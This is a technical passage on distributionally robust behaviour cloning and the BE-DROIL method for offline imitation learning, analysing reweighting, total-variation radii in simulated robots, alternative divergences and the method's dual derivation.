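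For linear models, the weights in the loss do not change the final policy if training drives the error to zero, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) Suppose the policy is a weighted sum of three features, and all three parameters start at zero. The common state has features (1, 0, 1) and expert action 0, and the rare state has features (0, 1, 1) and expert action 1. With squared loss, every gradient step adds a multiple of each feature vector to the parameters. The weights in the loss affect the size of these multiples, but the parameters always have the form α(1, 0, 1) + β(0, 1, 1). The only vector of this form that gives both expert actions is (−1/3, 2/3, 1/3), so training ends there under any weighting that drives the training error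 to zero.

In a third state with features (1, 1, 0), BC and DRBC therefore both output 1/3, whatever the expert would do. The parameters (0, 1, 0) fit the recordings equally well and would output 1 in that state, but training that starts with all parameters at zero cannot reach them, however the recordings are reweighted.

Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, training with fixed example weights, and robust training all converged to the same parameters. A mild penalty on parameter size made no difference. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, the training loss no longer reached zero and the three methods produced different parameters.

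Zhai and colleagues extend the theorem to very wide neural networks, on the condition that each example's weight settles at a positive value. DRBC doesn't satisfy this condition, because at every step it gives zero weight to the best-copied pairs. In a second version, for networks trained with a penalty, they drop the condition and show that if the training error falls below ε, the network's outputs differ from those of ordinary training by an amount of order √ε. Both versions rely on an approximation in which a wide network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer to ordinary networks.

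### Discrete actions

With discrete actions, BC and DRBC can agree even when much error remains. Suppose the learner with one output must choose 0 or 1, and the loss counts mismatches. Playing 0 is wrong 10% of the time, and playing 1 is wrong 90%. At ρ = 0.2, the worst-case error rates are 30% for 0 and 100% for 1, so both methods play 0.

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves this for classifiers in general. If each prediction is either right or wrong, the adversary gains the same amount from every mistake, so the worst case depends only on the error rate. A classifier with a lower error rate on the training distribution therefore also has a lower worst-case error rate, unless the worst case has already reached 100%. The proof covers ambiguity sets defined by f-divergences, a family of distances that includes total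 variation.

Practitioners usually train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error count, such as the cross-entropy loss. Hu and colleagues show that even with such a loss, robust training can return the best classifier for the training distribution, given unlimited data and a fully flexible model.

They also compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear classifiers and 50 random splits of each. Compared with ordinary training, training against an adversary that could reweight individual examples increased the ordinary test error on all eight datasets and reduced the error under the worst class proportions on only two. Training against an adversary that could change only the class proportions reduced that worst-case error on seven. On the letter dataset, ordinary training had an error of 14.3%, and 36.6% under the worst proportions. The corresponding errors were 15.2% and 34.7%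 with the unrestricted adversary, and 19.3% and 22.5% with the restricted one.

The conclusion is different for copying torques, which is a regression task. Training and testing use the same squared loss, so Hu and colleagues accept that robust training may give real robustness. They show that a robust solution is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, in which large errors have more influence on the gradient. In the two-state example, BC would find DRBC's answer of 0.3 if the gradients of common pairs were multiplied by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and those of rare pairs by 0.3/0.1 = 3. A steeper loss also gives outliers more influence, so Hu and colleagues warn that regression data must be free of them.

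### Networks that fit all the data

DRBC has nothing to improve when a network already reproduces every action in its recording. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the corresponding case in classification in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used group DRO, which divides the training set into groups and minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. In Waterbirds, the network must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on a land background. In CelebA, it must identify hair colour in portraits, and blond men are the smallest group. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a misleading cue. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

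| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, ordinary loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard settings, group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty, ordinary loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty, group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping, ordinary loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping, group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, every network classified at least 99% of each training group correctly, and Group DRO gained almost nothing on CelebA and MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, even though both networks fitted every training image. The argument from zero loss doesn't predict that gain. One possible reason for it is that cross-entropy approaches zero without reaching it, so the group weights can still affect a network that makes no training mistakes.

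A strong penalty on the size of the parameters, or stopping early, kept the networks from fitting all the training data. Ordinary training then fitted the rare group poorly, much as BC does when it must use one θ for both states. The strong penalty alone lowered ordinary training's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 35.7% on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO with the penalty. The fairest comparison uses each method's best settings. After a wider search for these, group DRO still led by 91.4% to 63.7% on Waterbirds, 88.9% to 47.8% on CelebA and 77.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI.

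Giving each group equal weight throughout training achieved much of the gain on images without an adversary, reaching 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but it reached only 64.8% on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in convex problems some fixed weighting always reproduces the robust solution, as the weights 0.7 and 0.3 do in the two-state example. However, finding that weighting requires solving the robust problem, and such a weighting may not exist for neural networks.

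These gains also depend on the groups being labelled in advance. DRBC's adversary has no groups and can reweight any recorded pair, so it is more like the free adversary that did poorly in Hu and colleagues' tests.

### Where error remains

The case for DRBC is that cloning seldom reaches zero loss in practice. The network may be too limited to copy the expert exactly, training may stop early, and the recording is finite. Reweighting can help more with some of these problems than with others.

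Weighting the loss has its clearest role when the model cannot fit all the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies networks in which only the last layer is retrained. That layer often has fewer trainable parameters than there are training examples, so it cannot fit them all. Weighting the loss still works in this setting, but the weights have to account for the size of the layer. When a rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the paper's formula for squared loss gives each rare example seven times the weight of a common one, while the usual rule, based on class frequencies alone, gives it four times the weight. With the same class balance but fewer than 2.5 examples per parameter, no weighting equalises the error rates of the two classes.

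The weights also matter temporarily, before training has finished. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With more weight on the rare digits, all four improved together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, ordinary and weighted training end at the same solution.

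This probably matters little in the DRBC runs by Agrawal and colleagues, because their two million steps amount to 256,000 passes over the hopper recording. If DRBC does better than BC after that much training, a limited network or noise in the recordings is a more plausible reason.

Finite data is the weakest of the three reasons. A policy trained on finite data makes errors on new states, but the robust loss measures errors on recorded states, and a flexible network can reduce those to zero. The robust loss can still help when the dataset is small. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO with 800 training samples raised the share of correctly classified minority examples from almost none to about half on one dataset, with some loss of accuracy on the majority.

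But when the model class contains the expert's policy, reweighting can do little about errors that come from too few examples. Suppose the recorded actions contain random noise with variance σ², and the learner again has a separate action for each state. BC estimates each state's action by the mean of its recorded actions, so with 90 recordings of the common state and 10 of the rare one, the expected squared errors are σ²/90 and σ²/10. Giving the rare state more weight leaves both means unchanged. If the rare state makes up 30% of states in deployment, the expected loss is 0.7σ²/90 + 0.3σ²/10 = 0.038σ² with or without the extra weight. Ten more recordings of the rare state would reduce it to 0.023σ².

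Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. For a broad range of models with a fixed number of parameters, no algorithm can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor if the model class contains the truth. BC with squared loss is maximum likelihood when the noise is normally distributed with constant variance. If the class does not contain the truth, they show that weighted maximum likelihood is the best choice in certain worst cases, but its weights depend on the actual deployment distribution, which is not available to DRBC.

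## What the radius covers: a sliding block whose friction changes

A block sliding across a table shows how large a physical change a given radius covers. Friction slows the block by 9.81c m/s every second, where c is the friction coefficient. With c = 0.5 and the hopper's time step of 0.008 seconds, the block loses 0.0392 m/s per step, so a speed of 1 m/s drops to 0.9608 m/s. If polishing the table lowers c by a tenth, to 0.45, the speed drops to 0.9647 m/s instead, a difference of 0.0039 m/s.

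In a deterministic world, each friction coefficient leads to its own next speed with probability 1. The two next-state distributions share no states, so the TV distance between them is 1. It would still be 1 if c fell only to 0.4999, because TV measures how much probability moves, not how far. Therefore, no kernel radius below 1 covers any change in friction, however small, and a radius of 1 admits every possible kernel.

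### How deterministic the simulator is

The hopper runs in the physics engine MuJoCo. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation, its simulations are deterministic, and two copies with the same integration state (the complete set of inputs to a step) produce identical output. An older version of the documentation lists one exception, sensor noise that the user can switch on.

According to the MuJoCo documentation, results can differ slightly between software versions, and tiny numerical differences grow quickly, especially when bodies touch. Reproducing a run exactly also requires saving the "warmstart" accelerations, which the engine carries over from the previous step as a first guess when it computes contact forces. The hopper's eleven numbers don't include these, so the same eleven numbers can lead to very slightly different next states. These differences matter for the TV distance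 only if they are comparable in size to the displacement that the new friction causes, and the documentation describes the effect of warmstarts as very small.

### Adding noise

Noise makes the two distributions overlap. Suppose each step adds a normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation σ to the block's speed, and the change in friction shifts the mean by δ. The two bell curves cross halfway between their means. On one side of the crossing, the first curve has probability Φ(δ/2σ) and the second has Φ(−δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The TV distance is the difference:

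TV = 2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1.

This gives a TV distance of 0.87 for δ = 3σ, 0.38 for δ = σ and 0.04 for δ = 0.1σ. For small shifts, the distance is close to 0.4 δ/σ. With σ = 0.01 m/s, a disturbance of 1% for a block moving at 1 m/s, the drop in c from 0.5 to 0.45 gives a distance of 0.16.

The table compares this with the occupancy radii that Agrawal and colleagues used for DRBC in their 2025 paper. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated two-legged robots, a runner and a walker. The kernel radii come from the lemma and the sharper bound derived earlier, with γ = 0.99. The last column gives the lowest friction coefficient that each sharper radius covers for the noisy block when the coefficient starts at 0.5.

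| Robot | Occupancy radius ρ | Kernel radius ρ', lemma | Kernel radius ρ', sharper bound | Lowest c covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.4992 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 0.0030 | 0.0043 | 0.4986 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 0.0051 | 0.0101 | 0.4968 |
| Ant | 0.6 | 0.0061 | 0.0152 | 0.4952 |

Even the largest radius covers a friction change of only about 1%. For the lemma's radius for the hopper to cover the 10% change, the noise would have to be about 0.78 m/s per step, nearly as large as the speed.

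The conversion also depends on a discount factor that DRBC's training loop never uses. With ρ = 0.2, the same trained policy has a kernel radius of 0.022 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0002 at γ = 0.999. The radius is larger at the smaller γ only because the first few steps get most of the weight. If all 1,000 steps of a run count equally, as they do in the recordings, the factor of 99 becomes 499.5 and the kernel radius is 0.0004.

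### Overlap over a whole run

A defender of DRBC can reply that a change may exceed the kernel radius but still leave the expert's states inside the occupancy ball, as the hopper's weak motors did. The occupancy distance ignores when a state occurs, and a block can pass through the same speeds at different times under different friction.

Suppose the expert launches the block at a speed drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 m/s and then leaves it alone. There is no noise, the state is the speed, and each run has 100 equally weighted steps. On average, the block moves during 26.0 steps with c = 0.5 and 28.8 steps with c = 0.45. Lower friction makes every moving speed at least as common as before and makes rest less common, so the TV distance between the two occupancies equals the increase in the share of steps spent moving, 0.028. A ball of radius 0.2 therefore contains the new distribution, although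 the kernel distance is 1.

This result depends on the random launch speeds. If every run started at exactly 1 m/s, the block would pass through one fixed list of speeds with the old friction and an almost entirely different list with the new friction, and the distance would be 0.26, outside the hopper's radius. Random speeds aren't enough if the state includes position and every run starts from the same spot. The possible pairs of position and speed at each step then lie on a line that shifts when the friction changes, so the distance is at least 0.28. It falls below 0.1 if the starting position also varies at random over a metre.

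It is hard to predict whether the hopper's occupancies overlap this well. Its starting states vary only slightly. Contact with the ground amplifies small differences and spreads the states out, but a good controller pulls different runs back towards the same gait. Most of the variety in a recording has to come from within the runs, because there are few distinct starting states. The Walker2d data, for example, contain only six, according to Agrawal and colleagues.

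Checking this requires running the expert in the altered environment, recording its states and estimating their distance from the nominal ones. Comparing the raw samples doesn't work, because two finite samples of continuous states share almost no exact values, so their TV distance is close to 1 even when both come from the same environment. A practical alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart. With equal numbers from each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the distance between the underlying distributions. Accuracy above 60% on new data therefore shows that the altered distribution lies outside a radius of 0.2, and accuracy above 80% shows that it lies outside a radius of 0.6. Lower accuracy doesn't show that the distribution lies inside the radius, because a better classifier might exist.

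A more direct test would measure the clone's average copying error on the expert's states in the altered environment and compare it with the robust loss. This is feasible in simulation because the experts are trained policies that can supply an action in any state. Agrawal and colleagues instead report the total reward in altered environments. A high reward means the policy works there, but the new state distribution could still be outside the ball.

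The defence also depends on counting only states. The 2025 paper's method uses a ball around the joint occupancy of state, action and next state, and the paper's bound for that ball is ρ'/(1 − γ), or 100ρ' at γ = 0.99. Without noise, a block moving at 1 m/s slows to 0.9608 m/s in the next state with the old friction and 0.9647 m/s with the new, so the two frictions almost never produce the same combination of state, action and next state while the block is moving. Including the next state raises the distance from 0.028 to about 0.28 in the example with random launch speeds.

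### Other distances

Other distances treat small displacements and new states differently. Let q be the nominal distribution and p the altered one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p log(p/q), and the chi-square divergence is Σ (p − q)²/q. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn q into p. The table gives each distance for a displacement δ in the next state.

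| Distance | Without noise | With noise σ | Can the ball include states absent from the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 1 | 2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1 | Yes, unless the user excludes them |
| KL | infinite | δ²/2σ² | No |
| Chi-square | infinite | exp(δ²/σ²) − 1 | No |
| Wasserstein | δ | δ | Yes, at a cost that grows with distance |

KL and chi-square divide by q, so they become infinite if p gives any probability to a state that q rules out. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) treats this as a shortcoming because the ball then excludes rare events missing from the data, and it recommends Wasserstein sets for that reason. TV does not divide by q, so its ball can include states that q rules out. But the 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that one can restrict any of these balls to distributions that give probability only to states q allows.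 DRBC in effect does this by taking the maximum only over recorded states.

The change in friction is small in Wasserstein distance, at 0.0039 m/s with or without noise. If a block moving at 1 m/s instead has a 0.002 probability of jamming and stopping dead at each step, the TV distance is 0.002 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.002 m/s. TV therefore suits rare, abrupt faults, and Wasserstein distance also suits small displacements that occur at every step.

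*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares worst cases numerically and concludes that those from a Wasserstein ball are likely to be more realistic than those from a ball that uses probability ratios. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a Wasserstein radius of 0 gives ordinary training on the sample average, and a radius equal to the greatest distance between any two outcomes gives classical worst-case optimisation.

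But a Wasserstein bound on one step doesn't automatically give a useful bound on a whole run. Suppose the altered kernel's next-state distributions lie within r of the nominal ones, and one step under the expert's control multiplies the distance between two nearby runs by at most L. The argument behind the occupancy lemma then gives

D ≤ γ(L D + r), so D ≤ γr / (1 − γL),

where D is the Wasserstein distance between the occupancies. This holds only if γL is below 1. TV needs no such condition, because the corresponding factor L is never above 1. For the lean controller at full strength, L is 0.7 and the bound is 3.2r. For the sliding block, L is 1 and the bound is 99r, or 0.39 m/s. With weak motors, the lean controller has L = 1.05 and there is no bound. The hopper's hard contacts can also make L large.

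A Wasserstein version of robust cloning would also have the problem of missing labels. The worst average loss is at most the ordinary average plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss between states. To use this bound, the user has to assume that the expert's actions change gradually, because the recordings contain no actions for states between the recorded ones. The user also has to choose how many radians of tilt count as much as 1 m/s of speed, which TV doesn't require.

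Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) compared all four distances in one reinforcement learning setting. Their paper, *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first bound on how many samples an algorithm needs with Wasserstein sets. Unlike their bound for TV, which doesn't depend on the radius, this one contains the factor (B + ρ')²/ρ'², where B is the largest distance between two states. For speeds up to 2 m/s and a radius of 0.0039 m/s, the factor is about 260,000. It isn't needed in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the radius is 0, so it probably comes more from the method of proof than from the difficulty of the problem. In a small gambling game, policies trained with each of the four sets were robust to changed parameters. However, the algorithm can request sample transitions from any state and action, which is impossible with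 a fixed recording.

### States that training never reaches

Allowing new states in the ball gives no information about them. Even lower friction takes the block to new states. Launched at 2 m/s from a fixed spot, it stops after about 0.41 metres with c = 0.5 and 0.45 metres with c = 0.45, so the old recordings contain nothing from the last 4 centimetres.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* calls this problem the curse of support shift and uses a two-state task to prove how serious it can be. The reward per step is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. In training, the learner starts in the good state and never leaves it. In deployment, the adversary can send it to the bad state, where one of two actions is more likely to lead back. Suppose the two actions lead back with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the kernel radius is 0.1 and the task lasts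 three steps. The wrong action then lowers the worst-case total reward by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the learner cannot find out which action is wrong by training in the original environment.

The difficulty remains if the training environment reaches the bad state only very rarely. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure the mismatch between training and deployment with a quantity called the supremal visitation ratio. They prove that learning can become exponentially hard if this ratio has no upper limit, and in a simulated task their learned policies got worse as it grew. Unlike these learners, DRBC can't explore the training environment, so it has only the states the expert visited.

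One way around this problem is to assume that the worst state is known to have zero value, for example because the robot has fallen and cannot get up. The adversary then gains nothing from sending the learner to any other unexplored state. Under this assumption, the TV problem is equivalent to one in which future rewards are scaled down and no next state becomes more than 1/(1 − ρ') times as likely as in training, so states with zero probability in training keep zero probability. At ρ' = 0.2, the limit is 1.25 times. *ORVIT* (2025) seeks an algorithm that needs neither such an assumption nor good coverage of the deployment states. The assumption helps little with imitation because it supplies a reward but not the expert's action.

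### Choosing the radius

Training with a larger radius covers more environments but may reduce accuracy in the nominal one. The right radius depends on where the policy will run. Two users with identical recordings need different radii if one deploys the block's controller on the original table and the other deploys it on ice.

Held-out demonstrations can't show which radius to use, because they come from the nominal environment too. Choosing the policy with the lowest average error on them would usually favour a radius near 0. In some other uses of distributionally robust optimisation, the ball guards against having too few samples, and the user can shrink it as the data grow. In the DRBC settings above, the radius is instead larger where there are more data, rising from 0.2 with 2,000 recorded pairs for the hopper to 0.6 with 8,000 for Ant. Agrawal and colleagues note that DRBC's radius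 and learning rate are tuned separately for each robot. In the 2026 paper, they picked the radius for their own method by comparing rewards in altered environments.

Someone without access to altered environments could use engineering limits, such as the lowest friction a floor is likely to have, and simulate the expert under those conditions to estimate how far its states shift. This requires a simulator and an expert policy that can act in it. Anyone with both could also record the expert at several friction levels and train on those data directly, which would cover states that the nominal recordings lack.

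## BE-DROIL: restricting the adversary to state distributions that some environment could produce

Agrawal and colleagues object that many distributions in DRBC's ball cannot arise under any admissible kernel. To address this, they presented BE-DROIL (balance equation-based distributionally robust offline imitation learning) at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026. It restricts the adversary to distributions that satisfy the balance equation.

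### A chain of three states

The earlier example with a single output θ shows what this restriction changes. Its expert plays 0 in a common state and 1 in a rare one. Here the common state is split into two states, A and B, and the rare state is called C. The recordings contain only the five transitions in the table, so C lasts one step and can only be entered from B. The example ignores the discount to keep the numbers simple.

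| Transition | Recorded share | Worst case with balance, ρ = 0.2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A to B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B to A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| C to A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |

The recorded shares of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At ρ = 0.2, DRBC's adversary raises C's share to 0.3 and leaves B with at most 0.2. But every visit to C follows a visit to B, so C can't be more common than B. If the adversary must satisfy this constraint, and the radius applies to transitions, it can raise C's share only to 0.2, by making B always lead to C.

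The best θ equals C's share in the worst case, which gives 0.1 for BC, 0.3 for DRBC and 0.2 for the restricted method. On the recorded distribution, their losses are 0.09, 0.13 and 0.10. If C's share rises to 0.2 in deployment, the losses are 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16.

The order of the states accounts for half of the reduction from 0.3 to 0.2. If the radius still applied to states, the adversary could raise both B and C to 0.25. Applying the radius to transitions halves the possible increase in C, because each extra visit adds a transition into C and another out of it.

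The balance equation excludes little by itself. An environment that jumped straight from A to C could produce a share of 0.3. In general, any state distribution that gives each starting state s at least (1 − γ)μ(s) satisfies the equation for some kernel, such as one that draws the next state from the same distribution whatever the current state. The limit in the example holds because BE-DROIL only reweights recorded transitions, and none of them goes from A to C.

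The restriction also does little when the learner can remain for a long time in a state where it copies the expert badly. In the two-state hopper, the adversary can make each lean last longer, which raises the share of time spent leaning almost as much as DRBC's adversary could.

### Removing the unknown kernel

For pairs of state and action, the expert's balance equation is

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) π(a|s) + γ π(a|s) Σ d(s̃,ã) T(s|s̃,ã),

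where π is the expert's policy and the sum runs over all previous states s̃ and actions ã. The equation contains the altered kernel T, which nobody can estimate from nominal recordings. Agrawal and colleagues therefore use the occupancy of triplets: state, action and next state. The product d(s̃,ã) T(s|s̃,ã) is the triplet occupancy d(s̃,ã,s), so the equation becomes

Σ d(s,a,s') = (1 − γ) μ(s) π(a|s) + γ π(a|s) Σ d(s̃,ã,s),

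with the first sum over next states s'. The kernel has disappeared, and the constraint is linear in d. Any solution still implies a kernel, namely d(s,a,s') divided by d(s,a).

The idea grew out of work on fixed dynamics. *Towards Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, 2026) describes two earlier methods that estimate the joint probability of the next state and action, then use a balance equation to look for a policy that, together with the dynamics, explains this probability. BE-DROIL instead uses a balance equation to limit the adversary.

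The triplet ball's radius of ρ'/(1 − γ) follows from the earlier lemma, because the transition to s' adds at most ρ' to the lemma's bound for states. The earlier coupling argument gives a sharper bound here too, ρ'/(1 − γ + γρ'). For the two-state hopper with weak motors, the triplet distance is 0.133, compared with 0.098 for states alone.

This ball is still larger than the original set of kernels, because the adversary can concentrate its whole allowance on one state as long as the resulting flows balance. In the worst case in the table, B's next-state distribution moves by 0.5. At γ = 0.99, a triplet radius of 0.2 corresponds to ρ' = 0.002, so that kernel is far outside the set that the radius represents.

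### Prices for breaking the constraints

Let w(s,a,s') be the ratio of the adversary's triplet occupancy to the nominal one. BE-DROIL measures the distance between the two occupancies as the average of f(w) over the nominal transitions, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = ½|w − 1| gives the TV distance.

For a fixed policy, the adversary maximises the average imitation loss subject to the balance equation and the radius ρ. The Lagrangian replaces both constraints with prices. Q(s,a) is the price of violating the balance equation at state s and action a, and τ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of distance. After collecting terms, the problem is

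min over Q and τ, max over w ≥ 0: (1 − γ) E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + ρτ + E[w e − τ f(w)],

where

e(s,a,s') = ℓ(s) + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a).

The first average is over starting states and the second is over nominal transitions, where a' is the expert's action in s'. The method can therefore train on recordings alone. This problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, because the constrained problem is convex and the nominal occupancy strictly satisfies its constraints.

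Q works like a value function in reinforcement learning, with the imitation loss in place of the reward. It predicts the discounted imitation loss from a state onwards. The error e is positive when the current loss plus the prediction for the next state exceeds the prediction for the current state.

Each weight appears in only one term, so the maximisation splits into a separate problem for every transition. Setting the derivative e − τf'(w) to zero and excluding negative weights gives

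w = max(0, (f')⁻¹(e/τ)).

Training then alternates between two updates:

1. Compute e and w for a minibatch of transitions, and take a gradient step on Q and τ to reduce the expression above.
2. Hold w fixed and take a gradient step on the policy to reduce the average of w·ℓ.

Agrawal and colleagues run a million such rounds with minibatches of 512. Q and the policy are both networks with two layers of 256 units.

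The first update also enforces the radius. The derivative with respect to τ is ρ − E[f(w)], so τ rises when the adversary is outside the radius and falls when it is inside. Equation 12 of the November 2025 preprint misprints the preceding equation's −τf(w) as −ρf(w), which breaks this mechanism. An implementation needs τ for the mechanism to work. In their 2026 paper, which applies the same loss to a pretrained model, Agrawal and colleagues print τ in the corresponding equation, but their pseudocode has ρ there again and also gives the term w·e the wrong sign.

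### From one threshold to many

DRBC is the special case of this formula in which f is the exact TV function and Q is constrained to have the same value q everywhere. The error is then e = ℓ − (1 − γ)q, and the adversary's best weight is 0 if e is below −τ/2 and 1 if e lies between −τ/2 and τ/2. If e were above τ/2, the adversary could gain without limit by increasing the weight, so τ must be at least twice the largest error. Only transitions with e = τ/2 can receive a finite weight above 1.

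Set λ = (1 − γ)q − τ/2 and give τ its smallest permitted value, which is M − λ. The expression becomes

E[(ℓ − λ)₊] + ρ(M − λ) + λ,

which is DRBC's dual for λ up to M.

When Q can vary, the method compares ℓ(s) with Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a') instead of with one number. A well-copied state can then gain weight because it leads to a badly copied one. In the three-state chain, suppose the loss is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere. One solution has τ = 0.4 and, up to a common constant, Q = 0 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.6 in C. The error is 0.2 for the transition from B to C, which gets weight 2, and −0.4 for the transition from B to A, which gets weight 0. DRBC would weight both transitions equally, because they start in the same state and so have the same loss.

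### The smooth substitute for total variation

The derivative of the exact TV function is a step, so it has no inverse for the weight formula. Agrawal and colleagues instead use the soft TV function that Seo and colleagues introduced for imitation:

f(w) = ½ log cosh(w − 1), which gives w = max(0, 1 + tanh⁻¹(2e/τ)).

The inverse hyperbolic tangent is defined only between −1 and 1, so the formula works only when e is strictly between −τ/2 and τ/2.

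| e/τ | Weight with exact TV | Weight with soft TV |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2.10 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 3.30 |
| 0.4999 | 1 | 5.61 |

The weight should be zero at the lower end, so a program can set it to zero there. At the upper end the weight grows without limit, and the preprint gives no rule for errors at or above τ/2. A program has to clip the errors or keep τ large enough that they stay below τ/2.

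The choice also limits the weight that one transition can receive, which makes BE-DROIL less sensitive to a single faulty recording. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common for training neural networks, the largest argument below 1 gives a weight of about 9.7. By comparison, DRBC gave the worst pair in a hopper minibatch about 52 times the ordinary weight.

Soft TV is never larger than TV, so the bound ρ'/(1 − γ) still holds, but a soft TV ball contains more distributions than a TV ball of the same radius. The chain's worst case in the table lies at a TV distance of 0.2 and a soft TV distance of 0.07. With a soft TV radius of 0.2, the adversary can raise C's share to about 0.28, close to the 0.3 that DRBC allows. In this example, replacing TV with soft TV undoes most of the restriction unless the user also reduces the radius.

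The size of the ball in the experiments is unclear. Agrawal and colleagues tuned BE-DROIL on Ant and kept the same settings for the other robots, but the preprint's list of those settings omits the radius.

### Treating every state as a starting state

The term (1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] requires samples of starting states, but recordings contain few. Agrawal and colleagues therefore treat every recorded state as a starting state, as related methods often do. This replaces μ in the balance equation with the distribution of all recorded states. The constraint then describes an expert who, at each step, restarts partway through a run with probability 1 − γ.

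For example, in a single run of 1,000 steps that never repeats a state exactly, the balance equation with the true start and γ = 0.99 would give the first step a weight of 10 and the last step a weight of 0.0004. The weights differ because the occupancy measure is discounted, while the recording counts all steps equally. If every state is treated as a start, step k gets the weight 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.01 at the first step, 0.63 at step 100 and almost 1 from step 500 onwards.

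The substitution thus keeps most of the run at its recorded weight, a benefit beyond having more samples. But it lowers the weight of the beginning. In a hopper run, the first half second (62 steps) keeps about a quarter of its ordinary weight, although the robot has to get through it in every deployment.

### A deterministic simulator leaves the adversary no choice

Because the weights multiply recorded transitions, the adversary can change how often a recorded outcome occurs but can't create a new one. In a deterministic simulator, each state and action has only one outcome, so reweighting can't alter the next-state probabilities. The adversary is left with the nominal kernel, and the balance equation has only one solution, the expert's occupancy measure. BE-DROIL, if solved exactly, would therefore learn the same policy as BC at every radius.

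The dual leads to the same result. A sufficiently flexible Q can satisfy Q(s,a) = ℓ(s) + γQ(s',a') on every recorded transition, which makes every error zero and every weight 1. Using recorded states as starting states, as in the 1,000-step run, changes which distribution is permitted, but the adversary still has only one available.

In principle, noise in the environment would give the adversary real choices. But a recording of continuous states seldom contains the same state twice, so a flexible Q can fit even noisy data as if they were deterministic.

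In practice, Q never fits the losses exactly. It takes one gradient step for each step of the policy, whose losses keep changing, and adjusting a network's prediction for one state also affects its predictions for others. Transitions whose losses exceed Q's current prediction gain weight. The higher scores that Agrawal and colleagues report for BE-DROIL in altered simulators must therefore come from this imperfect fit or from other differences in training. For instance, BE-DROIL samples its actions from a Gaussian policy during training and uses larger minibatches than the BC and DRBC baselines.

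### DrilDICE, an earlier method for uneven recordings

Most of BE-DROIL's machinery comes from DrilDICE, the method that Seo and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024 for uneven recordings under fixed dynamics. The adversary maximises

Σ d(s) ℓ(s) − α D(d, d_D),

where d_D is the distribution of the dataset, D is a distance of the same family as above and α is a fixed penalty. The distribution d must satisfy the balance equation for the actual, unchanged kernel.

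The resulting updates are nearly the same as BE-DROIL's. DrilDICE uses a Lagrange multiplier for each state instead of each state-action pair, which makes no difference when the recorded expert is deterministic. In DrilDICE, the user also fixes α, while BE-DROIL learns τ to match a radius. DrilDICE, too, replaces starting states with recorded states in its tests on simulated robots.

Under fixed dynamics, only the expert's own state distribution satisfies the balance equation exactly, because the data contain only the expert's actions. Permitting only this distribution is an advantage because the weights then correct for the uneven recording, provided that the data cover all the states involved.

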